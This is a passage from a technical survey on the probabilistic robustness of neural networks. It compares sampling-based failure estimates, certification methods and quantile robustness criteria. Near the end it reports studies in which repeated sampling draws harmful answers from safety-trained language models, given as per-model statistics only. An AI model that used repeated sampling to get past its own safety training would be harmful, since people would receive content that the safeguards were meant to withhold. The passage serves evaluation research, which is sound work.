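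| Network | Relaxed criterion (*PROVEN*) | Relaxed proof (PT-LiRPA) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 units | 76% | 56% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 units | 47% | 114% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 units | 16% | 262% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 11% | 137% |

Relaxing the proof gives much larger gains on the CIFAR-10 networks. The method also certified all six cases that α,β-CROWN had left unsettled on the 17-layer image classifier. If those certificates are right, the six cases were unsettled because the proofs were too loose, not because attacks had missed adversarial examples.

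There is reason to doubt them, because random samples miss extreme values in high dimensions just as random tests miss adversarial examples. If a hidden unit reads a whole CIFAR-10 image and its weights are spread like normal draws, then by the earlier calculation for uniform noise, an attacker could push it about 77 standard deviations above its mean. The highest of 350,000 random draws would reach only about 4.7 standard deviations, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the extrapolation in step 3.

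In one check on an MNIST image, the method's ranges for all ten class scores contained the exact ranges. But that network had only two layers, and exact ranges are rarely available for large networks. If the estimated ranges miss the scores produced by rare inputs that an attacker would look for, part of the 262% comes from relaxing the criterion, and a proof that covers every change would gain less.

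## Whether very small failure probabilities can be measured

Counting a network's errors on randomly changed inputs avoids the loose bounds of a proof and works for any network, but finding rare failures this way takes very many tests. Several methods need far fewer tests because they steer the tests towards failures, but most of them only estimate the failure probability and give no firm upper limit.

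### Plain sampling

Suppose that a network labels $n$ independent noisy copies of an image without a single error. If its failure probability on that image is $q$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $q$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If 3,000 tests produce no errors, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.1%. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without an error. One error in 3,000 tests raises the limit to 0.16%. The limit holds whatever the failing region looks like, as long as the tests are independent and come from the right distribution. The engineer also has to fix the number of tests, $n$, in advance. Anyone who decides after each result whether to continue needs a stricter formula,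 and Zhao lists several methods that use one.

Measuring a probability takes more tests than limiting it. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of an observed failure rate $\hat q$:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(|\hat q-q|\ge t\big)\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

Estimating the failure probability $q$ to within 0.001 with 95% confidence takes $\ln 40/(2\times0.001^2)$, or about 1.84 million, tests. That is enough for any $q$, and a small $q$ needs fewer. But an error of 0.001 is too large to be useful if $q$ is one in a million. Estimating a small $q$ to within 10% of its value takes about $384/q$ tests, which is 384 million in that case.

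Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run five million samples through a network with about two million parameters. At that speed, a claim that the failure probability is below one in a billion would take 25 days for a single image, because it requires three billion tests without a failure.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Webb and colleagues adapted a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for estimating particle transmission. It replaces one rare event with a chain of common ones. To rank changes by how near they are to causing a failure, it uses the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right one. The margin is negative for a correct label and reaches zero at a failure. The method works as follows:

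1. Draw 10,000 random changes and compute the margin of each.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the changes reach.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Give each copy up to 1,000 small random moves, and reject any move that takes it below the level. The copies spread out over the region above the level.
5. Multiply the running estimate by one tenth and return to step 2. When at least a tenth of the changes cause failures, multiply by the share that do and stop.

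A failure probability of one in a billion requires about nine levels, and no round involves an event rarer than one in ten. In the earlier example of a flat boundary with noise of $\sigma=0.1$, the first three levels lie 0.128, 0.233 and 0.309 from the image, and the ninth reaches the boundary at 0.600.

With these settings, nine rounds take about 90 million runs of the network. If the moves produced independent samples, the standard error would be about 9% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 120 billion runs to reach the same standard error.

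Webb and colleagues tried the method on their collision network, which has only six inputs. It found a violation of every property that has one, including the eight that ten billion plain samples had missed. A typical run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. On image networks, the method agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough to compare the two, but it needed more moves per round on the CIFAR-10 network than on the MNIST one.

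If an image has no failures, the levels keep rising but never reach zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum, and report a failure probability of zero. In one experiment the minimum was $e^{-250}$, or about 3 in $10^{109}$.

A positive estimate proves that failures exist, because it comes with a change that makes the network fail. An estimate of zero means only that the search found no failure before it stopped, so the image may still have some. The share of images with zeros is still an upper bound on the share that are robust, because an image without failures always gets a zero.

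### The last-particle test

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant that can run with two samples. Each round discards the sample with the lower margin, copies the other, and moves the copy at random while keeping its margin above that of the discarded sample. On average, each round removes a third of the remaining probability.

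If every new sample is independent, the number of rounds needed to reach a failure follows a known distribution, close to a Poisson with mean $2\ln(1/q)$, where $q$ is the failure probability. This allows a test with a stated error rate. For a threshold of one in ten billion, the mean is 46 rounds. If 64 rounds pass without a failure, the test certifies the image, and the chance of doing so wrongly is at most 1% for any $q$ above the threshold. With 40 moves per round, this takes 2,560 runs of the network, whereas plain sampling would need 46 billion runs without a failure to support the same claim. The number of rounds grows only logarithmically as the threshold shrinks, so a threshold of one in $10^{30}$ takes 167 rounds.

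The 1% guarantee depends on the new samples being independent, and a copy that has made 40 small moves is not independent of its original. Tit and colleagues prove that the guarantee becomes exact as the number of moves grows, but their proof does not show how far off it is at 40 moves.

One experiment suggests that the gap can matter. It compared the last-particle test, with a threshold of one in $10^{50}$, against an exact verifier on five properties for each of the 45 aircraft networks from the previous section. The verifier settled 219 of the 225 cases. Of those, the last-particle test certified all 107 properties that hold, but also nine of the 112 that don't.

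Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to a threshold that was still too high. This explanation is hard to believe for networks with five inputs. A region with $10^{-50}$ of the volume would cover about one ten-billionth of the range of each input, which is too fine for the single-precision numbers that networks normally use. The failures could lie exactly on the edge of the allowed region, where they have no volume, but otherwise the samples probably never reached them. All ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so the errors did not come from one unlucky run.

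The test is fast even on large networks. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet, with a threshold of one in $10^{15}$ and uniform noise of up to 0.02, it took about 1,500 runs and 34 seconds per image. 81% of the images passed.

### Using the gradient

Random moves are inefficient in thousands of dimensions, because few of them raise the margin. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) uses the network's gradient to guide them. Let $V(\delta)$ be the distance of the margin below zero, or zero if the change causes a failure, and let

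$$Z_\beta=\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathfrak{r}}\big[e^{-\beta V(\delta)}\big].$$

At $\beta=0$ every change has full weight, so $Z_0=1$. As $\beta$ grows, changes that don't cause failures lose their weight, and $Z_\beta$ falls towards the failure probability. The method raises $\beta$ in steps, uses its samples to estimate the ratio between successive values of $Z_\beta$, and multiplies the ratios. Between steps it moves the samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, as in path sampling for power means, or with a simpler version that takes one gradient step at a time.

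On an MNIST network, ten guided moves per step gave about the same average estimate as 500 or more random moves with Webb and colleagues' method. With fewer moves, their method gave much lower estimates. On a linear test problem with a known failure probability of one in $10^{12}$, the guided methods were clearly more accurate for the same amount of computation. When the probability was one in a million, this advantage disappeared as the amount of computation increased.

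In the most telling test, which used a ResNet18 and one ImageNet photograph with noise of up to 0.01, the guided methods found failures and gave positive estimates of their probability. Webb and colleagues' older method returned zero even with many samples and many moves, so an engineer using it alone would have missed these failures.

Tit and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many runs equals the true value. Individual runs of an unbiased estimator can still be far off. For example, an estimator that returns zero in 99 runs out of 100 and a hundred times the true value in the other is unbiased. Estimates of rare events often behave a little like this, so a single run is more likely to be too low than too high.

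### Testing against a threshold

Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, keep plain sampling but test only whether the failure probability $q$ is at most a threshold $\theta$. Their tool, PROVERO, also takes a margin $\eta$ and an error rate $\delta$. It returns "yes" with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $q\le\theta$, and "no" with at least that probability if $q>\theta+\eta$. It gives no guarantee for values of $q$ in between.

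PROVERO saves samples by starting with easy comparisons, against values far from the threshold. If a comparison is inconclusive, it halves the distance and tries again. For example, if the threshold is 10% and the true failure probability is 30%, it needs only 4,246 samples to conclude that the probability is above the threshold. It divides $\delta$ among all the tests it might run, so the total chance of a wrong answer stays below $\delta$.

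On MNIST networks with $\theta=0.0001$, $\eta=0.001$ and $\delta=0.01$, PROVERO used 80,424 samples per image on average. Baluta and colleagues report that a direct estimate would need 55 million, 687 times as many. However, they calculate the 55 million from a loose inequality, and Hoeffding's inequality would give 9.2 million. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution needs fewer samples than PROVERO, since answering "yes" if at most four of 10,600 samples fail meets both guarantees.

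A "yes" at these settings rules out only failure probabilities above 0.11%. A test this coarse can still indicate how large a perturbation an attack needs. For 38 networks, Baluta and colleagues looked for the largest perturbation limit at which PROVERO still certified failures as rare, with $\theta$ and $\eta$ both at 0.001. Across images within each network, this limit correlated with the smallest limit at which PGD succeeded, with an average correlation of 0.86. The flat-boundary formula predicts such a correlation because it relates the error rate in noise to the distance to the nearest error.

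### Estimates and upper limits

| Method | Runs of the network | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling without failures | 3 billion for one in a billion | Upper limit | Valid at the stated confidence |
| PROVERO | About 80,000 for 0.11% | Yes or no | Valid at the stated confidence |
| Multilevel splitting | About 90 million for one in a billion | Estimate | None, though a positive value proves that failures exist |
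| Last particle | About 2,600 for one in ten billion | Yes or no | Valid only if new samples are independent |
| Gradient-informed sampling | Depends on the settings | Estimate | Correct on average, but one run can be far too low |

The methods that search for failures all assume that the margin rises as the search approaches one. Suppose an image has two failing regions. One lies behind a flat boundary and has a probability of one in a billion. The other is a pocket with a probability of one in a million, surrounded by a wide band of changes with very low margins.

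Splitting starts with 10,000 random changes, and there is a 99% chance that none of them lands in the pocket. The first round then discards everything in the band, and small moves can't cross the band. The method moves towards the flat boundary instead and gives an estimate of about one in a billion, which is a thousand times too low. Repeating the run doesn't reliably expose the mistake, because there is a 74% chance that 30 runs all miss the pocket. Their estimates would then agree closely and have narrow error bars. Three million plain samples would have a 95% chance of hitting the pocket at least once.

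In Ford and colleagues' slices through image space, errors formed large connected regions, which suggests that such pockets are not typical. But the ResNet18 result shows that splitting can also miss failures that other methods find. There is little systematic evidence on how often this happens, and Zhao noted in 2025 that no benchmark existed for evaluating probabilistic robustness. A careful engineer could report two figures for the same image, such as a firm upper limit of one in a million from three million tests without a failure and a smaller estimate from splitting, and base a safety claim only on the first.

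### From one input to all inputs

The failure rate over all inputs is much easier to measure. A few fragile inputs account for most of it and usually make it large enough to estimate by plain sampling, as Wang and colleagues did. Robey and colleagues' CVaR-trained network mislabelled 6.23% of randomly changed images. Testing 10,000 images with one random change each would give that rate to within about half a percentage point.

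The number of test images limits how small a failure rate can be measured. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 test images with one random change each, its total failure rate is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. Testing a thousand noisy copies of each image doesn't lower that bound, because a kind of image that makes up 0.03% of all inputs could fail every time and still be missing from the test set. A computer can generate unlimited noise, but someone has to collect and label the images. Supporting the strictest on-demand target in IEC 61508, less than one failure in 10,000 demands, would take about 30,000 independent labelled inputs without an error.

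Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, test individual inputs and combine the results into a statement about all inputs. Their "tower robustness" is the total PR defined earlier, for uniform noise. For each test image, they use an exact binomial test to check whether the failure probability is at most $\kappa$, with an error probability of at most $\alpha$. At $\kappa=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.05$, an image needs 299 draws without a failure to pass, about three times as many as Robey and colleagues used. Mu and Lim avoid approximate confidence intervals, which can mislead when failures are rare. The simplest one has zero width when there are no failures, as if the probability were known to be zero.

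Let $A$ be the share of images that pass. Some may have passed by mistake, and images that don't pass could fail every time. Mu and Lim conclude that

$$\text{total PR}\ \ge\ (1-\kappa)\,\frac{A-\alpha}{1+\alpha}.$$

This bound is lower than it needs to be. If $P$ is the share of images that truly meet the limit, then $A$ is at most $P+\alpha(1-P)$, so $P$ is at least $(A-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. The denominator should therefore be $1-\alpha$. With $A=0.9$ and both settings at 0.01, the corrected bound is 89.0% instead of 87.2%.

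On CIFAR-10, Mu and Lim report a lower bound of over 90.6% for a CVaR-trained network and just above 80% for a PGD-trained one. These figures treat the share $A$ measured on 10,000 images as exact, so they estimate a lower bound without allowing for the choice of images. Counting errors directly gives a tighter result with less computation. If Robey and colleagues' 93.77% accuracy under random changes came from one change to each of 10,000 images, the 95% lower confidence limit would be 93.4%. Testing each image separately is worth the extra computation for someone who needs the quantile accuracy. It also allows sampling to be combined with proofs, since an image that a verifier has certified needs no draws.

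In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to every test input and compute the network's mean squared error over the whole set. They repeat this with fresh noise to find the limit that the error stays below in 95% of draws. This takes little computation, but averaging over the data first hides rare failures. Among their 1,000 MNIST images, one that failed in 1% of draws would barely change the average, so the 95% limit would stay almost the same.

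## What each criterion costs in accuracy and training data

Bunzel measured how much clean accuracy adversarial training costs by comparing robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a closely related design:

| Test set and limit | Robust networks | Mean change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | −7.6 |
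| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), 8/255 | 38 | −17.5 |

Only two robust networks are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by 0.4 points. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks lose less accuracy than the others. They average 93.65% on clean images, about two points below the 95.3% to 96% of ordinary networks with similar designs. But some of the ten trained on far more images than the ordinary networks did, so the comparison probably understates the loss.

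### A task where robustness must cost accuracy

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label is $+1$ or $-1$, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ weak features is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small.

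With $d=3{,}072$ and $\eta=3/\sqrt d=0.054$, a single weak feature predicts the label only 52% of the time, but the average of all the weak features is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who can move every feature by $2\eta=0.108$ shifts that average from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, so it is wrong 99.87% of the time. The same attack barely affects the strong feature, whose values are 2 apart.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that when the strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, a classifier with clean accuracy $1-\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack. For example, a classifier that is 99% accurate can misclassify at most a fifth of the inputs whose strong feature is wrong, so it must follow the weak features on at least four fifths of them. The attacker reverses the weak features of the other 95% of inputs, which makes them look exactly like inputs with a wrong strong feature.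 The classifier then follows the reversed weak features at least 80% of the time, so its accuracy under attack is at most $0.2\times95\%=19\%$. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

This trade-off comes from the task itself, so more data can't remove it. With little data, adversarial training can instead raise clean accuracy, as it did when Tsipras and colleagues trained on small subsets of MNIST. On the full data set, it lowered clean accuracy.

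Random noise causes almost no trade-off in the same task. Uniform noise that moves each weak feature by up to $2\eta$ mostly cancels in the average. At a tolerance of $\rho=0.01$, the classifier that uses the weak features passes on 99.78% of inputs, 0.09 percentage points below its clean accuracy.

### The reply from separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes don't overlap, unlike the two classes in that task. For pairs of images with different labels in four datasets, they measured the largest difference in any single pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images differed by 0.212, nearly seven times the usual perturbation limit of 0.031. The smallest ratio was three, for SVHN, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images.

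If all images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, the simple rule of choosing the class with the nearest member withstands every change of up to $r$. For example, a cat image changed by at most $r$ is still within $r$ of a cat and at least $r$ from every dog. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on changes.

This proof shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists but not how to learn it. Applying the rule requires every possible cat and dog image. With only the training images, a new cat photograph can easily be closer to one of the dog images than to any of the cat images.

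Yang and colleagues therefore blame current training methods. The robust networks they tested did much better on training images than on test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced this gap for two of the methods and raised both clean and adversarial accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalize, and emphasizes that the amount of training data matters.

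### How far more data can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how much more data and larger networks would help. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

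where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of images, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the artificial images are.

The fit predicts that accuracy under attack levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. The best network in the study reached about 74% with more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Matching human accuracy would take roughly $10^{30}$, about a billion times as many.

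In one study, people scored no higher than about 90% on the attacked images, because the original label no longer fitted about a tenth of them. Under the worst-case criterion, the original label still counts as the right answer for those images, although people would reject it. Yang and colleagues' measurements don't rule this out, because they compared only images in the collections, and an attacked image can lie between two classes. The 90% figure is uncertain because the study was small and the figure comes from a very long extrapolation.

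Much of the current loss in clean accuracy therefore probably comes from methods and data, but the loss remains. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as hard to handle. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains one network against attacks of several strengths. Giving clean images more weight raised a large network's clean CIFAR-10 accuracy from 94.19% to 94.56% but lowered its accuracy under attacks of strength 8/255 from 48.27% to 46.63%. The same change raised both accuracies for a smaller network.

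### Two Gaussian classes

Robey and colleagues calculated exactly how much a quantile guarantee reduces accuracy in a simple case. Two classes form round clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, with means at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Perturbations are drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $\varepsilon < \|\mu\|$.

A linear rule has a flat boundary, so any piece it cuts off the ball around an input is a cap. An input on the correct side passes at tolerance $\rho$ if this cap holds at most a share $\rho$ of the ball's volume. This means the input must be at least $v$ from the boundary, where $v$ is the distance at which the cap holds exactly a share $\rho$. Requiring a margin of $v$ on both sides has the same effect as moving each class mean a distance $v$ towards the boundary, so the best linear rule is the usual one for means $\mu(1-v/\|\mu\|)$ and $-\mu(1-v/\|\mu\|)$.

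In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume is near its surface, and the position of a random point along any one direction is close to normal with standard deviation $\varepsilon/\sqrt d$. So

$$v\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)\quad\text{for }0<\rho\le\tfrac12,\qquad v=\varepsilon\quad\text{for }\rho=0.$$

With $d=3{,}072$, $v$ is 4.2% of the radius at $\rho=0.01$ and 8.6% at one in a million. The table gives the resulting error rates for two equally common classes with $\|\mu\|=2$ and $\varepsilon=1$:

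| Criterion | $v$ | Inputs that fail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error | 0 | 2.28 |
| Quantile, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.042 | 2.51 |
| Quantile, $\rho$ = one in a million | 0.086 | 2.78 |
| Worst case | 1 | 15.87 |

For any fixed positive $\rho$, the gap between quantile error and clean error shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, while the worst-case gap doesn't shrink. Robey and colleagues prove the same for linear regression with normally distributed inputs.

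These gaps are differences between two scores of a classifier, not losses of clean accuracy. When the classes are equally common, the boundary halfway between them is optimal under all four criteria in the table, so choosing it for worst-case robustness does not reduce clean accuracy.

Worst-case robustness does reduce clean accuracy when one class is rarer. If the rarer class makes up 10% of inputs, the best worst-case rule moves the boundary towards it, and clean error rises from 1.22% to 1.92%. All of this increase comes from the rarer class, whose error rate rises from 7% to 18%. At $\rho=0.01$, clean error stays at 1.22% to two decimals.

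### Nearly free, or nearly nothing

Robey and colleagues read the theorem as good news, because it shows that a classifier can be protected against most changes while giving up almost nothing. A sceptic can reply that this is possible only because the guarantee is so weak. For a linear rule, passing the quantile test at $\rho=0.01$ is the same as withstanding every change of up to 4.2% of the radius.

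Both readings are correct. If the disturbances are random, they do little harm in this model, and a guarantee that is easy to obtain is enough. That guarantee offers very little protection against an attacker, as the results for the CVaR-trained network show.

The shrinking penalty for the quantile guarantee also depends on keeping the radius fixed as the dimension grows. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, an attacker can move the input farther in larger images, while $v$ at $\rho=0.01$ stays at 0.042. The penalty for the worst-case guarantee then grows with dimension, and the penalty for the quantile guarantee stays the same.

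The model gives little reason to use a special training method, because the ordinary rule is already optimal when classes are equally common. But real networks have curved decision boundaries, and CVaR training did raise their quantile accuracy, so the theorem omits something that matters in practice.

### How many examples each criterion needs

In learning theory, the VC dimension of a class of rules measures how difficult it is to choose from the class. It is the largest number of points on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension.

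Robey and colleagues prove that, for any small $\rho_0$, there is a class of rules for which worst-case learning needs on the order of $\log_2(1/\rho_0)$ examples, while learning at any tolerance from $\rho_0$ to $1-\rho_0$ needs only a constant number. For $\rho_0$ equal to one in a million, the construction works as follows:

1. Choose 21 inputs whose perturbation sets don't overlap, all with the correct label 1.
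2. Around each input, mark out many tiny regions.
3. For every subset of the 21 inputs, define a rule that answers 0 in one tiny region around each input in the subset and 1 everywhere else.

Under the worst-case criterion, each rule fails on exactly the inputs in its subset. Every pattern of failures is possible, so the VC dimension of the losses is at least 21. The regions' combined probability around any input is at most $\rho_0$, so at a tolerance of $\rho_0$ or more, none of these failures count and all the rules get the same score.

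The relaxed problem is easy because the choice of rule no longer matters. The saving in this construction is also modest, a factor of about 21 for a tolerance of one in a million, although Robey and colleagues call it exponential. They trained all their networks on the same full data sets, so their experiments don't test whether quantile training needs fewer images.

Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, show that the advantage can disappear. They add another region of probability exactly $\rho$ around each input, and every rule is wrong there. This uses up the tolerance, so any further error, however rare, makes the input fail. Every pattern of failures is then possible again. For every $\rho$, they obtain a class of VC dimension at most 1 that can't be learned under the quantile criterion from any number of examples when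 the learner must return a rule from the class. The noise in their proof is uniform over an ordinary ball, as in Robey and colleagues' theorem.

The two results are compatible because each proves only that some suitable class exists. Together they show that allowing rare failures doesn't by itself make learning easier.

The difficulty comes from the jump in the score at $\rho$. Raman and colleagues prove that any class with a finite VC dimension is learnable if the score changes gradually with the failure probability $q$. One such score is $\min(q/\rho,\,1)$, which gives an input with a failure probability of 0.5% a score of 0.5 at $\rho=0.01$. This score is CVaR for the 0–1 loss. Robey and colleagues replaced the quantile loss with CVaR to make training practical, and this change also makes the problem learnable. Learning may still take many examples. Ignoring logarithms, the upper bound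 on the number needed grows like $1/\rho^2$, so at $\rho=0.01$ it is 10,000 times the bound for the average failure probability.

Another remedy is to leave a safety margin by training at a stricter tolerance $\rho^*$ than the tolerance $\rho$ used for evaluation. With enough examples, the learner's error at $\rho$ will be almost as low as the lowest error any rule in the class achieves at $\rho^*$. The bound on the number of examples grows like $1/(\rho-\rho^*)^2$, so a narrow margin may require many examples. Training on the worst case gives a similar guarantee at every positive $\rho$ and for any noise distribution on the set, but relative to the lowest worst-case error in the class, which may be high.

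### Wrong answers that pass the test

Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found a different problem with the quantile criterion, which checks the noisy copies of an image but not the image itself. If a network mislabels a cat photograph but labels 99.5% of its noisy copies correctly, the photograph passes at $\rho=0.01$. This requires a thin spike of the wrong class that reaches the image. With a flat boundary, at least half of a mislabelled image's noisy copies would be mislabelled too.

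As a result, the criterion doesn't reduce to clean error at any tolerance. With the gradual score $\min(q/\rho,1)$, setting $\rho=1$ gives the average failure probability, and larger values of $\rho$ push every classifier's score towards zero.

Bungert and colleagues repair this by taking the larger of two losses for each input:

$$\max\big\{\mathbf 1[h(x)\ne y],\ \mathbf 1[q(x,y)>\rho]\big\}.$$

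Averaged over inputs, this is the clean error plus the share of inputs that the network labels correctly but whose failure probability exceeds $\rho$. Those inputs usually lie close to the decision boundary, so the second term acts like a measure of the boundary's length, and Bungert and colleagues call it a probabilistic perimeter. Worst-case error is likewise the clean error plus the share of correctly labelled inputs that lie close enough to the boundary for an attacker to push them across it. The repaired criterion, which uses the gradual score in the second term, does approach clean error as $\rho$ grows.

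As $\rho$ approaches zero, even the repaired criterion can favour a classifier that is far from the best under attack. One of Bungert and colleagues' examples has three data points. Two belong to the first class and make up 40% and 20% of the data, and the third belongs to the second class and makes up 40%. A classifier can mislabel only the 20% point and still have the lowest possible relaxed error, 20%. Random noise around the first class's 40% point has zero probability of landing exactly on the mislabelled point, but an attacker can move it there. This raises the error to 60%, while the best classifier under attack has an error of 20%. Including nearby real data points in the noise distribution removes the problem.

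The repair made little difference. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose or fell by about a percentage point or less. When the original method's network mislabelled an image, it usually mislabelled all 100 noisy copies too. It labelled most copies of some mislabelled images correctly, but the repaired method didn't clearly reduce the number of such images. Bungert and colleagues attribute this to estimating CVaR from a few random draws. Reporting clean accuracy next to quantile accuracy, as Robey and colleagues do, already limits how many such images can go unnoticed.

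The same experiments show a loss of accuracy that the Gaussian theorem doesn't predict. When Bungert and colleagues lowered the training tolerance of the original method from 0.5 to 0.01, clean accuracy fell from 90.74% to 81.73%, and quantile accuracy at $\rho=0.01$ fell from 81.57% to 69.96%. Robey and colleagues also found that larger training tolerances tended to work better. Both results suggest that the loss comes from the training algorithm rather than the guarantee itself.

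## What a small failure probability means after many uses

Suppose that a network fails on each use with probability $p$ and that the uses are independent. The chance that $k$ uses all go well is $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^k\approx 1-e^{-kp}.$$

If each use fails independently with probability $p=0.001$, the probability of at least one failure is 10% after 100 uses, 63% after 1,000 and 99.3% after 5,000. The expected number of failures in $k$ uses is $kp$, so a failure probability of one in a million leads to an average of 100 failures in 100 million uses.

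### How the tolerance depends on scale

A tolerance is therefore hard to judge without knowing the number of uses and the harm from each failure. If each of $k$ uses fails with probability $p$, and each failure does harm $H$, the expected total harm is $kpH$. A photo album that mislabels one picture in a thousand makes about 100,000 mistakes in 100 million pictures, and its users may hardly care. If each failure could kill someone, even a failure rate of one in a million would be too high, because 100 million uses would produce about 100 failures.

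Some failures are so harmful that the aim is to have none. Keeping the chance of any failure in 100 million uses below 5% requires a failure probability below about one in 2 billion. By the earlier rule for clean test runs, showing this with 95% confidence requires 5.8 billion tests without a failure. The ratio of tests to uses is the same at any scale, so plain testing would need about 58 times as many inputs as the system will ever receive.

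### How repeated tries approach the worst case

If a random change to an input causes an error with probability $q$, the network makes no errors on $k$ independent changes with probability $(1-q)^k$. At $k=1$, the average of this probability over inputs is the network's probabilistic robustness. As $k$ grows, every input with a positive $q$ eventually fails, so the average falls toward the share of inputs with $q=0$. This share is the worst-case accuracy, ignoring changes with zero probability.

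The expected highest loss also rises with the number of random changes tried. In the toy case, where ten of the 10,000 changes cause failures and the maximum loss is 8, it is 0.12 for one change, 1.3 for 100, 5.4 for 1,000 and 7.95 for 5,000.

In high dimensions, repeated random sampling approaches the worst case extremely slowly. In the earlier example of a flat boundary under uniform noise, an attacker could move a CIFAR-10 image 77 standard deviations towards the boundary, while the largest movement among a billion random changes would be only about six. Heavy use exposes many more failures than a short test does, but it is still a very weak form of attack.

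### When the tries are not independent

The formula overstates the risk when someone keeps submitting the same input to a network that gives it the same answer every time. If the network always fails on 0.1% of photographs and never on the rest, a person who submits one photograph 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, rather than the 63% that the formula gives.

Shared causes can make failures cluster. Fog can affect every car in a city on the same morning, and a faulty update reaches every user at once. An average of 100 failures a day could mean about 100 every day, or 10,000 on one day in a hundred and none on the others. Emergency services could probably cope much better with the first pattern.

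If uses are independent but differ in risk, the chance of at least one failure is $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the failure probability of use $i$. Suppose 999 uses each have a one-in-a-million chance of failing and one more has a 50% chance. That single use accounts for 99.8% of the expected failures, so a test that leaves it out gives almost no information about the total.

### Language models

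A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. Some systems always choose the most likely token, but many choose at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Whether the model fails can therefore depend on the prompt, the random draw, or both.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would occur about 2,500 times a day.

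Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much a single answer per prompt can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to five models with safety training, and another model judged the answers:

| Model | Harmful answer when always taking the likeliest token (% of requests) | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws (% of requests) |
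|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

The repeated-tries formula also applies to the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear in the last column even if the model never gave a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo suggests that the judge makes this mistake less often. If false alarms were equally likely for every answer, they could occur at most about once in 50,000 answers, too rarely to explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

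### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability that a model outputs a particular token when given a random input. Their models had one, two or four layers and always chose the most likely token, so failures depended only on the input.

Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions, each of which draws its tokens independently. Two imitate English and Spanish words, and three imitate Python code. The others produce hexadecimal strings, capital letters after "He screamed" or "She screamed", and a list of letters matched with words. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. They then chose up to 256 output tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about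 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling would almost always return zero.

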